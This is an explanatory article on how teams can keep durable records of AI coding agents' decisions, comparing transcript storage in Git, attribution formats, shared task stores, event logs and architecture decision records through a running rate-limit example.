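| Workpad: test results | The load test at 100 passed; the timeout at 300 appears only if worker A kept the note | Worker A |
| Related tickets | Error message, "Done"; error message, "Duplicate" | The orchestrator and workers B and C |
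| Follow-up ticket | Raise the cap once the larger database is running | Worker A |
| Status history | "Human Review", then "Merging", then "Done" | The engineer and the agents |

The follow-up ticket clearly improves on the pull request. Under *opensymphony*'s rules, an agent that finds a worthwhile improvement outside its task must file a ticket with a description and acceptance criteria, and link it to the current ticket. Worker A's remark about the larger database would become a separate ticket. When the largest client asks for a higher limit, the new engineer could follow the link from the rate-limit ticket and see that worker A had proposed raising the cap after the database upgrade. The rules don't require a link to the upgrade's ticket, so the engineer might have to check separately whether the upgrade is finished.

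The tracker would also show that B's and C's work overlapped. Symphony prevents two agents from taking the same ticket, but it doesn't check whether different tickets describe the same work. Once someone marked C's ticket as a duplicate, Symphony would delete C's workspace, and C's version would survive only if the agent had already pushed it to the repository.

The load test at 300 is less certain to end up in the record. Worker A might record it as a test result, or replace it with the successful test at 100 when tidying the workpad. The move to "Merging" would show approval of the whole change, but not whether the engineer had considered the number. The engineer could have required confirmation from the start by adding "The service's owner confirms the cap in a comment" to the ticket's test plan. Worker A would then have had to treat the work as incomplete until the comment appeared.

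## Can session transcripts be kept with the code?

A transcript would include worker A's load test even if no agent had mentioned it in the pull request or the ticket. GitHub keeps the logs of sessions on its own servers, but many agents run on developers' machines. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deletes transcripts there after about 30 days by default. The new engineer arrives after six months, so somebody would have to copy the transcript somewhere safer before it is deleted.

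### How Entire stores a session in Git

Entire, a start-up, makes an open-source program that runs in the background while a developer works with an agent. It relies on hooks, which are commands that another program runs automatically at set moments. Danjou, in *How Entire Works Under the Hood*, used Claude Code to trace the process through Entire's source code. It works roughly like this:

1. Hooks in the agent run when a session starts, when the developer sends a prompt and when the agent finishes a turn. The agent already writes its transcript to a file, and Entire reads the prompts, file changes and token counts from it.
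2. After each turn, Entire saves a snapshot of the project on a shadow branch, a temporary local branch outside the developer's own history. The developer can return to the snapshot if the agent goes wrong.
3. When someone commits, a Git hook adds a trailer to the message, such as `Entire-Checkpoint: 7c19e04ab2d3`.
4. Another hook copies the transcript and prompts into permanent storage under that number. Entire calls the result a checkpoint.
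5. At the next `git push`, a third hook uploads the checkpoint along with the code.

Entire originally put every checkpoint on one shared branch, separate from the code. In July 2026, *Introducing Ref-Based Checkpoint Storage* (Marvin, 2026) announced an alternative that stays fast as the history grows and lets several agents save at once without competing to update that branch. It gives each checkpoint its own ref, a named pointer to data in the repository. According to Entire's *Checkpoint storage*, this is now the default for new repositories, while older ones keep the shared branch until someone switches them.

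An ordinary `git clone` fetches branches and tags, so it copies transcripts on the shared branch but not those in the separate refs. If the shop used the new storage and moved to another host with an ordinary clone, it would leave the transcripts behind.

Sessions and checkpoints don't always match one to one. A long session with three commits produces three checkpoints. If the orchestrator combined worker A's limiter and worker B's error message in one commit, a single checkpoint could cover both sessions. Worker C's session would normally produce none, because Entire creates a checkpoint only when a commit follows. Someone could attach the session to a checkpoint afterwards, but they would have to know that a discarded version was worth keeping.

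### A format that links lines to conversations

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a draft data format that links ranges of lines to the conversations that produced them. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a coding agent, released it in January 2026 for any tool to use. A record for the rate limiter might look like this:

```json
{
  "version": "0.1",
  "id": "c0a81f52-6d1e-4b7a-9a35-2f4be7d01c66",
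  "timestamp": "2026-06-03T11:20:00Z",
  "vcs": {"type": "git", "revision": "<commit identifier>"},
  "files": [{
    "path": "orders/limiter.py",
    "conversations": [{
      "url": "<address of worker A's session>",
      "contributor": {"type": "ai", "model_id": "<model name>"},
      "ranges": [{"start_line": 12, "end_line": 31}]
    }]
  }]
}
```

This record attributes lines 12 to 31 of the limiter to an AI model in worker A's session. The line numbers refer to the file as of that commit. To trace a line in the current file, a tool uses Git to find the commit that last changed it, then looks up that commit's record and finds the range that contained the line.

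The format has no field for the reason behind a change, so readers have to find it in the linked conversation, and that link is optional. A valid record can identify lines 1 to 50 as AI-written without giving a model, commit or conversation. After a handoff, the record can list a different contributor for a range of lines, but only by type and model. Two workers using the same model would look the same unless the record also linked to their sessions.

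Cursor lists four non-goals for Agent Trace: tracking legal ownership or copyright, tracing which training data influenced the code, assessing whether a contribution is good, and requiring a particular interface. Cursor also lets each tool choose where to store traces, such as in local files, Git notes or a database. The draft is still unpolished. For example, its schema accepts version numbers with two parts, such as 1.0, but its samples use 0.1.0.

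Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, supports the format. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026) argues that a repository with these records can always link back to the context behind its code. Those links work only while the host keeps the conversation and lets the reader open it. In April 2026 the consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) advised teams to assess tools that use Agent Trace and reported early signs of adoption.

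### Git notes as an index to transcripts

Git can attach a note to a commit without changing the commit. A team could put a whole transcript in a note. Git AI, an open-source tool now part of OpenAI, uses notes only as an index. Each note lists the files in a commit and the lines each session wrote. It also gives the agent, the model, the person responsible and the address of the full session. The transcripts stay on the developer's machine, in Git AI's cloud or in a store the team runs.

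This keeps the notes small and the conversations out of the repository, but the new engineer would need access to both. Git AI's *Changelog* says that in its team product, only the person who created a session can read the raw transcript. This rule protects developers' privacy, but it would also prevent the new engineer from reading about the load test if a predecessor had run worker A.

### Rebasing, squashing and moved lines

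Developers often rewrite their commits before merging them. Rebasing, for example, recreates a series of commits on top of newer code and gives each one a new identifier. Data that Git stores under the old identifier doesn't move to the new one automatically.

| | After a rebase | After a squash merge | When lines move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entire's trailer | The link survives, because it is in the commit message | The link survives only if the new message includes the trailer | Entire links whole commits, not lines |
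| Agent Trace | Each tool decides what to do | Each tool decides what to do | An optional hash can identify an unchanged range in its new place |
| Plain Git notes | Notes stay with the old commits unless the user configures Git to copy them | Notes stay with the old commits | Notes apply to commits, not lines |
| Git AI's notes | Git AI copies them to the new commits | Git AI merges them, but needs extra automation for merges on a hosting site | Git AI loses the link if someone renames the file with `git mv` |

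Scarlett (2026), writing on Entire's behalf in *The Entire CLI*, says the link can survive a squash merge, while Danjou warns that squash merges break it. Whether it survives depends on the new commit's message, as with GitHub's session-log trailer. GitLab drops the original commits' trailers by default, but Entire provides a message template that keeps them. The shop would need to set up this template before merging, since it can't add a trailer to a merged commit without rewriting the main history.

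Entire's `entire blame` command labels each line according to the commit that introduced it and, by design, doesn't guarantee who wrote that line. Suppose worker A wrote the limiter with a cap of 300 and the engineer changed it to 100 by hand before the commit. Entire could record that the commit contained work by both, but without the transcript or other evidence it couldn't show which of them chose 100.

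Agent Trace's hash is more precise, but it no longer matches if someone reformats the block of lines or changes one character. A hash is a short code calculated from the text, so a match shows that the block is very probably the same. Agent Trace can also use Jujutsu, a version control program whose change identifiers stay the same through a rebase, but most teams use Git.

Git AI tries to repair the links by detecting rebases, squashes and similar operations and rewriting the notes, usually within 5 to 100 milliseconds. According to its changelog, several teams found that squash merges, copied repositories or rebased branches had lost notes or attached them to the wrong work, and the developers later rewrote this part of the program. In repositories with about 1,000 commits an hour, some users' notes never reached the shared repository because too many people were updating the same ref.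 Git AI now offers such teams a separate server, but notes stored there are no longer kept with the code.

whogitit, another tool that uses notes, offers a simpler fallback for squash merges. Users can write a summary note for the new commit or accept the pull request comment as the record.

### What a transcript adds to the commit

Entire and Cognition also argue that the reasons for a change disappear with the conversation. Scarlett adds that a diff doesn't show where a person changed the agent's work. According to Cognition, developers often emailed patches to one another when Git appeared in 2005, so it made sense to send only the changed lines. Cognition thinks the scarce resource is now context, which people and agents both need before they can change code safely. Entire and Cognition both sell tools that would benefit from wider use of such records.

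In *Entire.io Hands-On*, Dwyer tested the idea on a small web application by asking Claude Code to create a user account. The resulting commit changed six lines in three files. Its message described two repairs, including the replacement of an unmaintained password library that crashed during registration, but didn't mention the original request for an account. The transcript showed much more work, including three failed attempts to start the server and 80 calls by the agent to its model.

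Dwyer considers this the strongest case for Entire. But the commit message already gave the technical reason for replacing the library, which is what a later developer would most likely want. The transcript added the original request and the failed attempts. Worker A's transcript would add more, because "Add rate limiting to orders service" gives no reason for the number 100.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) studied what such transcripts contain in real projects, using almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public repositories whose developers used Entire. The September 2026 release includes more than 229,000 prompts and 2 million tool calls, or about 13 and 110 per session. In 41% of sessions, agents wrote more than 99% of the committed code. The share of such sessions rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months.

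Only 59.4% of the code that agents wrote reached a commit, and people deleted about 30% of it. Baumann and colleagues checked 100 of these deletions by hand, and in 92 the code did not reappear in the commit in any form. A rejected approach of this kind would exist only in the transcript, where the developer's next message might explain the rejection.

In 50.2% of turns in Claude Code sessions, developers interrupted the agent or pushed back on its work with corrections, refusals or reports that something was broken. An AI model labeled the pushback, so the figure is approximate. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Developers therefore expressed many of their decisions by correcting the agent, as the engineer who warned about retries did, rather than by answering its questions.

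Some of these corrections came before the agent had changed anything. In 14.7% of the turns that developers interrupted, the agent's last action was to present a finished plan, though this made up only 0.1% of all tool calls. If the developer then chose a different plan, the diff would not show the old one.

The collection covers only volunteers who published their sessions, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository. It also misses sessions in which the developer abandoned the agent's work entirely, because nobody committed the logs. Those sessions are the most likely to contain a failed approach that a later agent should avoid.

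Some transcripts also lack the agent's reasoning. Baumann and colleagues found reasoning traces in more than 6,600 sessions, a little over a third of the total. In the others, a reader would have to infer the reasons from the actions. The load test would make that easy for worker A's cap, but it would be harder if an agent had chosen between two libraries without testing either.

### Recovery, history and the problem of length

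In *Checkpoints Are Recovery, Not History*, Bob (2026) objects to treating saved states as a record. Bob, who writes as an autonomous agent with its workspace in Git, compared how several coding tools undo an agent's mistakes. Most save snapshots that let a user go back a step. Bob thinks this is useful, but warns that hidden snapshots do not explain a change, reach other people's machines or let anyone review what happened. Bob would use commits to record history and journal entries to record intent, and discard checkpoints once they have served their purpose.

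The objection applies to Entire's shadow branches, which are temporary and stay on one machine. It applies less to the permanent checkpoints, since colleagues can fetch them and follow the trailer from the commit. It still partly applies because a permanent transcript may contain the reason for a decision without anyone having stated it in a form that a colleague could find or question.

The length of transcripts makes this worse. Gao and Chen worked with a SWE-chat release of 5,850 transcripts totaling 10.4 GB, an average of about 1.8 MB each. The largest was 61.8 MB. If an average transcript were plain English, it would contain about 300,000 words and take about 20 hours to read. Much of it is formatting, copied files and command output that a reader could skip, but the new engineer would still have to find the load test.

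Search would help when the engineer knows what to look for, such as "300" or "timeout". Entire can also optionally generate a summary when it saves a checkpoint. A summary is quicker to read, but the model that writes it could leave out the 300 cap, just as worker A could have left it out of the pull request. Cognition expects later agents to work better if they can retrieve this context, but whether they do needs testing separately from whether people can read it.

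Old transcripts can also be difficult for software to read. Gao and Chen found four incompatible formats in SWE-chat and wrote a separate program to extract events from each. Some agents changed files through terminal commands instead of a dedicated editing tool. Without extra code to recognise those commands, the researchers would have recorded no documentation activity for one family of agents. A team that wants to search its transcripts in ten years should keep the tools that can interpret them, or convert the transcripts to a common format.

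### The cost of storage

The SWE-chat average gives a rough idea of how much a team would need to store. The yearly figures below assume 250 working days and no compression.

| Sessions a day | Data a day | Data a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 GB | 44 GB |
| 300 | 0.53 GB | 133 GB |
| 1,000 | 1.8 GB | 444 GB |

If storage costs two cents per gigabyte a month, the team with 300 sessions a day would pay less than $3 a month to store a year's transcripts. Sessions longer than those in SWE-chat would cost more to store, while compression would reduce the total. The average SWE-chat session also has three checkpoints, so the uncompressed total would be higher if each checkpoint kept its own copy of the transcript up to that commit.

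Copying the data is a bigger problem than storing it. With Entire's shared branch, an ordinary clone would include every transcript, and downloading 133 GB at 100 megabits a second would take about three hours. An orchestrator that made a full clone for every ticket would wait that long each time, though it could clone only the branches it needs. The new storage avoids this problem because ordinary clones don't include the separate refs.

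Danjou also criticised Entire for having no retention policy. Sessions from abandoned pull requests and brief experiments would stay on the shared branch along with the useful ones. A team could delete transcripts after a fixed period, but it would have to set that period without knowing which decisions somebody might question later.

### Secrets and personal data

A transcript can contain anything the developer types or the agent reads, including passwords, access keys and customers' details. In Dwyer's test, the password for the new account appeared in full in the stored prompt and again in a command the agent ran. Dwyer also found a working API key on a local shadow branch, because Entire had copied a file that Git was supposed to ignore. Entire now filters such files out of its snapshots and does not push shadow branches. These findings come from one test, so they don't show how often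 secrets leak.

Entire removes suspected secrets before it saves a transcript. It looks for known formats and for strings that seem random enough to be keys. The protection varies with the kind of data:

| Content | What Entire does |
|---|---|
| Keys in known formats, and long random strings | Tries to remove them by default |
| Short or predictable passwords | May miss them |
| Personal data that matches set patterns | Removes it only if the team turns this on |
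| Names, addresses and account numbers in ordinary text | Can use an optional AI model to find them, but only with the shared branch |
| Screenshots and other images | Leaves them unchanged |

The optional model runs when the developer pushes checkpoints to the shared branch, but repositories with the new default storage push their checkpoints without running it. A team that turned on the model without knowing this could wrongly believe the model had removed customers' names.

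Entire describes redaction as a safety net, not a guarantee. Anyone who can read the repository can read its checkpoints, which in a public repository means everyone. The shop could keep its transcripts in a separate private repository or stop Entire from uploading them. But if they stayed on one developer's machine, the new engineer would probably never see them.

Before releasing SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues added their own filters, using one program to find personal data in prompts and replies and another to find credentials. They also did not collect images attached to prompts. This protects people who use the dataset, but it doesn't alter the transcripts in the developers' public repositories.

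Agent Trace reduces the exposure by linking to a conversation without storing it. Cognition counts this as an advantage, since personal data stays out of the trace records. Git AI's notes also link to conversations without storing them. The team can then control access to the transcripts separately and delete one without changing the repository, but it has to keep the transcript store running for as long as it wants the links to work.

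### When a transcript has to be deleted

European Union data protection law lets people, in many circumstances, require an organisation to erase their personal data. Suppose worker A's load test printed a real customer's name and address, and Entire saved the output. If the customer asked the shop to erase those details, the shop might have to remove that part of the transcript, even though the rest explained the cap of 100.

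Removing one transcript from the shared branch is difficult in Git because each commit's identifier depends on the commits before it, so the shop would have to rewrite every later commit. Removal is easier with separate refs, since the shop could replace or delete one checkpoint without touching the others. In either case, copies could remain on colleagues' machines, in backups, or on the hosting site until it cleared out unused data. The model provider might also hold a copy of the session under its own retention terms, and changing the repository would not affect that copy.

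A transcript store outside Git could delete old sessions automatically, which would make these requests rarer and easier to handle. But if the shop kept sessions for only 90 days, the transcript describing the load test would be deleted three months before the new engineer arrived.

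## When do agents need a store of their own?

Suppose the shop's agents keep their task list in a shared file, and workers B and C open it at the same time. B writes its name next to the "error message" task and saves the file. C, whose copy doesn't include B's change, adds a note about another task and saves too. C's version replaces the whole file, so B's name disappears, and no program reports an error. Another worker could then start the task B had already claimed.

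A tracker on a server avoids this because it updates each ticket separately. But it needs a network connection and limits how often agents can write to it, and two agents can still start the same work. Some developers have therefore built stores specifically for agents.

### How two workers can share a task list

The simplest protection is a version check. Each save includes the version number that the writer last read, and the store rejects the save if someone has changed the file since. C would have to reload the file, find B's name and try again. This protects the file, but it doesn't stop B and C from both writing the error message.

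A lease can do that. In a SQL database, which stores data in tables that programs change with written commands, worker B could claim the task like this:

```sql
UPDATE tasks
SET owner = 'worker B', lease_until = '11:30'
WHERE name = 'error message'
  AND (owner IS NULL OR lease_until < CURRENT_TIME);
```

The database lets only one command change a row at a time. If B and C both try to claim the task, the first succeeds and the second changes nothing, because the task already has an owner.

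A time limit on claims matters because agents crash. Orka's *Architecture* describes a system for running agents. The system locks each conversation without a time limit, so if the task holding the lock crashes, no other task can continue the conversation until someone deletes the crashed one. A lease is a claim that the worker has to renew regularly. Beads' *bd heartbeat* explains that when a worker stops renewing, another command can make its task available again.

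However, worker B might only be slow. If its lease runs out during a long build, C can take the task while B is still working on it. In Beads, B's next attempt to renew the lease would fail, signaling it to stop, but by then both workers may have written part of the error message. Some stores also let workers ignore leases. In KiwiFS, a store of shared pages, anyone can still edit a page that another agent has claimed, so the documentation recommends version checks as well.

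Leases also don't stop agents from repeating finished work. Suppose B completes the error message at 11:20 and gives up its lease. When C asks for the same task at 11:25, nobody holds it, so the command above succeeds and C writes the message again. The store must also record that the task is done, and C must check this before starting. In the SQL example, adding `AND status = 'open'` performs this check.

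An event log keeps the steps that led to the current state. For B and C, it might contain the following:

| Time | Worker | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 11:02 | B | Takes the lease on "error message" |
| 11:03 | C | Asks for the same lease and is refused |
| 11:20 | B | Marks the task as done |
| 11:20 | B | Gives up the lease |
| 11:25 | C | Takes the lease on another task |

A program can work out the current state by applying these events in order. The log also preserves C's refused request, which would never appear in a pull request.

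If B and C work on different machines, each may have its own copy of the log. Conflict-free merging combines the copies using fixed rules that give the same result whatever order the events arrive in. For example, the rules might keep every comment and label but only the latest title. The merging is called "conflict-free" because the copies end up identical, even if the workers disagree. Two disconnected workers can still each take the same lease in their own copy, and they would discover the clash only when they reconnected.

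As with Symphony's tickets, none of these methods would reveal that two differently named tasks described the same work.

### Beads and its move to Dolt

Steve Yegge, a software engineer, announced Beads in late 2025 as a way for agents to store their tasks outside the context window. The tasks, called beads, are linked in a graph. A "blocks" link means that one task must close before another can start. An agent runs `bd ready` to list the open, unblocked tasks, and can claim the first one in the same step. A "discovered-from" link connects a new task to the one an agent was working on when it found it, so worker A could link its proposal for a higher cap to the rate-limit task.

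When agents create numbered tickets in separate copies, two agents can both create number 7. Beads instead calculates a short identifier, such as `bd-a1b2`, from the task's title, description, creator and creation time. It adds an extra value to avoid collisions and lengthens the identifiers as the database grows.

Beads originally stored tasks in SQLite, a database that runs inside another program, and copied them to text files in Git so that teams could share them. DoltHub's *Multi-Agent Persistence* (2026) says that this copying was too fragile, that agents overwrote one another's changes, and that an agent could become hopelessly confused when it tried to close a task another agent had deleted. In early February 2026, according to DoltHub's *Restoring Beads Classic* (2026), Yegge moved Beads entirely to Dolt, a SQL database with branches, merges and a version history like Git's. Dolt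 can merge changes to different fields of the same task, and its version history lets an agent look up what happened to a deleted task.

Gas Town is Yegge's program for running many agents with Beads. DoltHub, which makes Dolt, reports that Gas Town struggled with more than four agents at once before the move to Dolt, and ran about 160 on one machine afterward. A forthcoming version reportedly ran about 600 across several machines. These figures count only agents running at the same time, so they don't show how much useful work the agents did or how many duplicates they avoided.

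Beads supports several agents writing at once only if the team runs a Dolt server, because the default setup allows one writer. Beads normally saves a new version after every change, but turns this off by default for servers because saving that often caused errors when many agents were writing. The server's version history is therefore less detailed. If worker A changed a note from 300 to 100 between two saved versions, the history might contain only 100. Beads does keep a separate table of events for auditing.

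Beads can store decisions too. Its *Architecture Overview* lists "decision" as a type of task, and every task has fields for design notes and the reason for closing it. Worker A could record the 300 cap in any of these, but Beads doesn't require this.

Such a note could also disappear later. One version of the Beads documentation describes a command that replaces the text of tasks closed for at least 30 days with summaries about 70% shorter. The documentation warns that the original text is permanently lost and advises against using the command where a team needs a full audit trail. Another page, *bd gc*, describes a cleanup that deletes closed tasks after 90 days by default and combines old versions in Dolt's history. If the shop ran this cleanup with the default settings, the rate-limit task could be gone before the new engineer arrived.

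A more selective command, `bd prune`, keeps a closed task if an unfinished one contains its identifier. It could therefore keep the task that explains the cap, provided worker A included that task's identifier in the newer task to raise the cap and the newer task is still open when the command runs.

### The grite experiment

grite also stores tasks for agents, but it needs no database server. It adds each action to an event log stored in Git refs, alongside the project's code, and rebuilds the task list from that log. Sarkar (2026), in *Before the Pull Request*, describes how it works. Each event contains the action, the time and the agent's identifier. grite calculates the event's own identifier from its contents, so a later alteration would no longer match. Agents can also sign events, although a signature doesn't show that a stated reason is true.

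When grite combines two copies of the log, it keeps all comments and merges label changes, but uses only the latest value for a title or description. If worker B described the error as "too many requests" and C changed the description to "service unavailable", the current task would show only C's version, but the log would keep both. Sarkar tested the merging rules with hundreds of generated sets of events in random orders, and the copies always ended up identical with no comments missing. A file-based system that kept only the latest copy of each task lost one of two labels added at the same time.

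Sarkar then measured how leases and shared state affect duplicate work. The agents were short scripts that repeatedly picked a task from a fixed pool, worked on it and marked it as done. Sarkar ran groups of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 agents under three conditions. In the first, agents picked tasks freely. In the second, an agent had to take a lease on a task before starting it. In the third, the agent also checked whether another agent had already finished the task.

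| With 32 agents | Share of completed work that was duplicate | Conflicting edits | Distinct tasks finished per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 0.78 | 410 | 2.33 |
| Leases only | 0.64 | 138 | 3.84 |
| Leases and shared state | 0.00 | 48 | 8.00 |

Duplicate work increased with the number of agents when they had no coordination, but stayed at zero for every group size when they had leases and shared state. Leases alone helped only a little because they stopped agents from doing the same task at the same time, but not one after another. After an agent finished a task and released the lease, the next agent could take the lease and repeat the work, as C did at 11:25.

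The figures imply that agents completed about 10.6 tasks per round without coordination and 10.7 with leases alone, including duplicates. With shared state they completed only eight, but none were duplicates.

Leases performed less well in a separate run with more competition for tasks. Agents repeated finished tasks 180 times with leases alone, 36 times without coordination, and never with leases and shared state. Conflicting edits also rose, from 104 without coordination to 192 with leases alone. The lack of shared state explains why agents kept repeating tasks, but not why the number of repeats rose. Sarkar doesn't adjust these totals for how much work the agents completed, so they don't show that leases made each completed task more likely to be a duplicate.

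Sarkar concludes that agents need both leases and shared state. The experiment supports the need for shared state, but it didn't test shared state without leases, so it can't show how much the leases contributed to the result. Leases probably matter when two agents start the same task before either has finished.

The results also come from scripts written by the tool's developer, and the tasks were abstract and involved no coding. A real agent might ignore a lease, misread a task or complete only part of it. Sarkar acknowledges that the size of the effects will differ in real projects and leaves a trial with real coding agents to future work. DoltHub's figures come from real agents, but they can't confirm Sarkar's result because they don't include a measure of duplicate work.

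### Rebuilding a project's state from its events

Event sourcing treats the event log as the authoritative record and calculates everything else from it, much as a bank calculates a balance from past transactions. dos Santos Filho (2026), in *ESAA*, applies this to coding agents, which can propose changes but cannot write to the project themselves. A change goes through these steps:

1. The agent sends its proposal in a fixed format.
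2. The orchestrator checks the format and whether the agent's role permits the change. It logs a rejection if either check fails.
3. If the proposal passes, the orchestrator writes the files and appends the event to the log.
4. It recalculates the task list from the log, a step called projection.
5. To verify the list, it replays the log from the beginning and compares hashes of the two results.

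A completed task can never reopen. If someone finds a defect, the orchestrator adds a new task for the repair, so the original result stays in the history.

dos Santos Filho tried this on a clinical dashboard with four agents using real models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Over about 15 hours, the log recorded 30 claims and 30 completions among its 86 events. The replay check passed, although 19 of the project's 50 tasks were still unfinished. There was no comparison group, so the trial can't show whether event sourcing reduced mistakes or duplicate work. The orchestrator also never rejected a proposal, so the trial didn't show how well the system handles invalid ones.

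The log was only about 15 KB, or roughly 175 bytes per event, which is enough to record who claimed a task and when but leaves little room for reasons. To keep the log short, dos Santos Filho had also stopped recording some of the orchestrator's actions, including file writes, reasoning that readers could infer them. An event log can therefore be complete enough to rebuild a task list without explaining any design choices.

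*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, a system that records much more. Its log includes every model request and reply, and every tool call and result. It also links each event to the earlier event that caused it. In a demonstration where the system researched three companies for an investor, the log grew to 671 events and included 103 model calls. A reader could trace a claim in the final report back through its evidence to the model call that produced it. In a similar log, the new engineer could trace the number 100 back to worker A's load test.

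Replaying such a log reuses the models' stored replies instead of running the models again. A model can give a different answer to the same prompt, so a second run might choose a cap of 200 instead of reproducing the original decision. It would also cost money and might repeat actions such as sending an email. ActiveGraph hashes each complete request and uses the hash to find the stored reply. If someone has changed the prompt, the hash no longer matches, and ActiveGraph makes a new model call in normal mode. In strict mode, it stops at the first difference from the original log.

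A successful replay shows that the program can reproduce its recorded state from the stored replies. It doesn't show that the model would make the same choice again, or that the choice was good.

The stored replies also save model calls when someone forks a run, which means copying its log up to a chosen point and continuing from there with something changed. If someone forks a 200-step run at step 150, the earlier steps need no new calls. The new engineer could fork worker A's run just before the load test, tell the agent about the larger database, and see what cap it chooses.

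But the fork can't undo anything that happened outside the log. If worker A's load test had filled the orders database with test orders, they would still be there. In a follow-up, Nakajima (2026), in *Replay Is a Family of Assertions*, therefore qualifies the earlier claims about replay and forking. The paper examines 5,540 runs from simulated experiments and asks what would happen if someone cut each log at every possible point:

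| Question | Result for 317,296 possible cuts |
|---|---|
| Can a program rebuild the recorded state? | Yes, at every cut |
| Can the run continue safely from there? | Yes at 160,076; only by reusing stored replies at 120,969; no at 36,251 |

The 36,251 unsafe cuts came after a request to a model but before its reply, so no one could tell from the log what had happened to the request. Even the safe cuts are safe only if the outside world still matches the log at that point. Nakajima also found that 121 of the runs were forks of other runs, and all of them had copied the earlier events correctly. But none of these forks were made after a model call, so they provide no evidence about the harder cases. A small public test forked a run after a stored reply without repeating the call, but it used a simulated model.

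The order of events can also affect the result. If two parts of a program respond to the same event by writing different values, the last one to run determines the outcome. Replay reproduces that order, so it can make an accidental result look deliberate. Nakajima's first paper leaves open how to order events when several agents write to the same graph at once, as the shop's workers would.

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this problem by giving each agent its own log, which only one process can write to. The system, developed at Amazon, keeps the logs in Git and records each planned action before starting it. To go back to an earlier point, it records the rewind in the log and restores the files it can, but it doesn't remove the later events. Readers could therefore still find a failed approach after the agent had abandoned it.

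### Databases and workflow engines for crash recovery

Agents can share tasks and leases through an ordinary SQL database that doesn't keep the history of each value. Orka, for example, uses SQLite for task results, conversations and messages between agents. Its table of plans has one row per task, so an updated plan would normally replace the old one. A team that wants to keep earlier versions has to add an event table or use a versioned database such as Dolt.

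Workflow engines save the result of each step in a process so that, after a crash, they can continue without repeating finished work. According to Nakajima's follow-up, Temporal, DBOS and Restate all reuse saved results this way. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, also lets users return to a saved point, but it reruns the later steps, including any model calls.

AWS Samples' *Orchestrator* shows how this works for coding agents. The orchestrator checks a request, gathers the relevant GitHub issue or pull request, starts an agent and waits for it to finish. It saves its progress at each stage so that it can resume from the last saved point after a crash. If the agent crashes, the orchestrator looks on GitHub for a branch, commits or a pull request to see how much work exists. It would find no record there of a load test that produced no commit.

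The program keeps one table for the current state of each task and an append-only table for events. It passes on the results of only the last five steps so that each checkpoint stays under a 256 KB limit. By default, it keeps task data for 90 days, so the new engineer would arrive too late to read it.

Saving state can't remove every uncertainty after a crash. Eisenach and colleagues point out that carrying out an action and recording its result are separate operations. If the program crashes between them, the log may contain a request to send a payment but no record of whether the payment went through. Someone has to check with the payment service, or the service has to recognise and ignore repeated requests.

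### What an A2A task keeps

The Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, is a standard way for agents from different developers to send one another tasks and results. It gives those agents a common format for a handoff. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* lists the fields of a task:

| Field | Content | In the orders case |
|---|---|---|
| Task and context identifiers | The task, and the group of interactions it belongs to | The limiter, and the rate-limit work as a whole |
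| Status | The current state | Completed |
| Artifacts | The results | Worker A's code |
| History | Messages exchanged during the task | The orchestrator's instructions and worker A's replies |
| Metadata | Additional data | Possibly the rejected cap |

The task has no separate field for a reason or for the person who approved a choice. Its history contains messages between agents, not everything an agent did internally. The A2A specification makes it a design principle that agents can work together without sharing their internal thoughts, plans or tools. The load test at 300 would be in the task only if worker A included it in a message, a result or the metadata. A program can also ask for only the most recent messages, as Google Cloud's *Method* explains, and might then miss an early exchange about the cap.

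Using A2A doesn't guarantee a durable record, because how long a task lasts depends on the software that handles it. PraisonAI's A2A server keeps tasks in memory, so a restart would erase them. Pydantic's *fasta2a*, a library for building A2A servers, defines how to save and load tasks but leaves the choice of storage to the developer. The shop would therefore need to choose a database for its tasks and decide how long to keep them.

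### When a separate store repays its upkeep

A store for agents is most useful when many of them choose their own tasks from the same list. These agents need leases and shared completion state, and they may write too often for a tracker's API limits. A store with local copies also suits agents that work offline. A single orchestrator that assigns every task, as Symphony does, doesn't need a separate database to prevent two agents from taking the same ticket.

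The drawback is that a team has to maintain another system. In *Beads Migration to Embedded Mode (bd 1.0+)*, leonletto reports that upgrading to Beads 1.0 broke every Beads project on one user's computer. Beadbox, which makes an app for Beads, describes another user who spent nine and a half hours on problems with Beads. The same upgrade had switched that user's project to a different storage mode, which hid the existing tasks behind an empty database. These are individual reports, so they don't show how common such problems are.

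The text file that Beads exports leaves out the database's version history, so it can't replace a full backup. According to the release notes for a test version of Beads 1.3.0, users should make their backup before installing it, because the new program changes the database before it exports anything. An engineer who upgraded first would have no copy of the old database if the change went wrong.

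The Beads project recommends using GitHub Issues, Linear or Jira instead for teams of more than ten people, for people who don't use Git and for work that needs live updates. It warns that Beads' Git-based synchronisation works poorly when large teams make frequent edits. DoltHub's report of 160 agents on one machine may be consistent with this warning, since agents there can write to a single server, while a team on many machines has to keep separate copies synchronised.

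A team can also use both kinds of store. A task in Beads has a field for the number of a GitHub issue or Jira ticket, so agents can keep their leases and small subtasks in Beads while people follow the main ticket. Important decisions should then also go on the ticket, because people would otherwise have to search Beads for them, and a routine cleanup there might delete them.

The shop had three workers and one orchestrator working on the rate limit. An ordinary tracker would be enough for a group that size, with the error message as a single ticket and a comment explaining why worker A rejected 300. If the shop later ran 30 agents that chose their own tasks, a separate store could prevent enough duplicate work to justify maintaining it.

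## What should a written decision record contain?

Pull requests, tickets and agents' databases all have room for worker A's reason for rejecting 300, but none of them requires it. An architecture decision record is a short text file, usually stored beside the code, with a set place for the reason. Michael Nygard introduced the format in a 2011 Cognitect post, *Documenting Architecture Decisions*, which is itself written in that format.

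Nygard wanted to help people who join a project and find a puzzling decision. If they don't know the reasons for it, they can either accept it blindly, which may preserve a rule that no longer makes sense, or reverse it blindly, which may damage something it protected. The new engineer at the shop has the same two options with the number 100.

### The parts of a record

Each record covers one decision in one or two pages. It has a number, a short title and four parts:

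- Context: the facts and pressures behind the decision, in neutral language.
- Decision: what the team will do, in full sentences that begin "We will".
- Status: "proposed" until the people involved agree, and then "accepted".
- Consequences: everything that follows from the decision, including the drawbacks.

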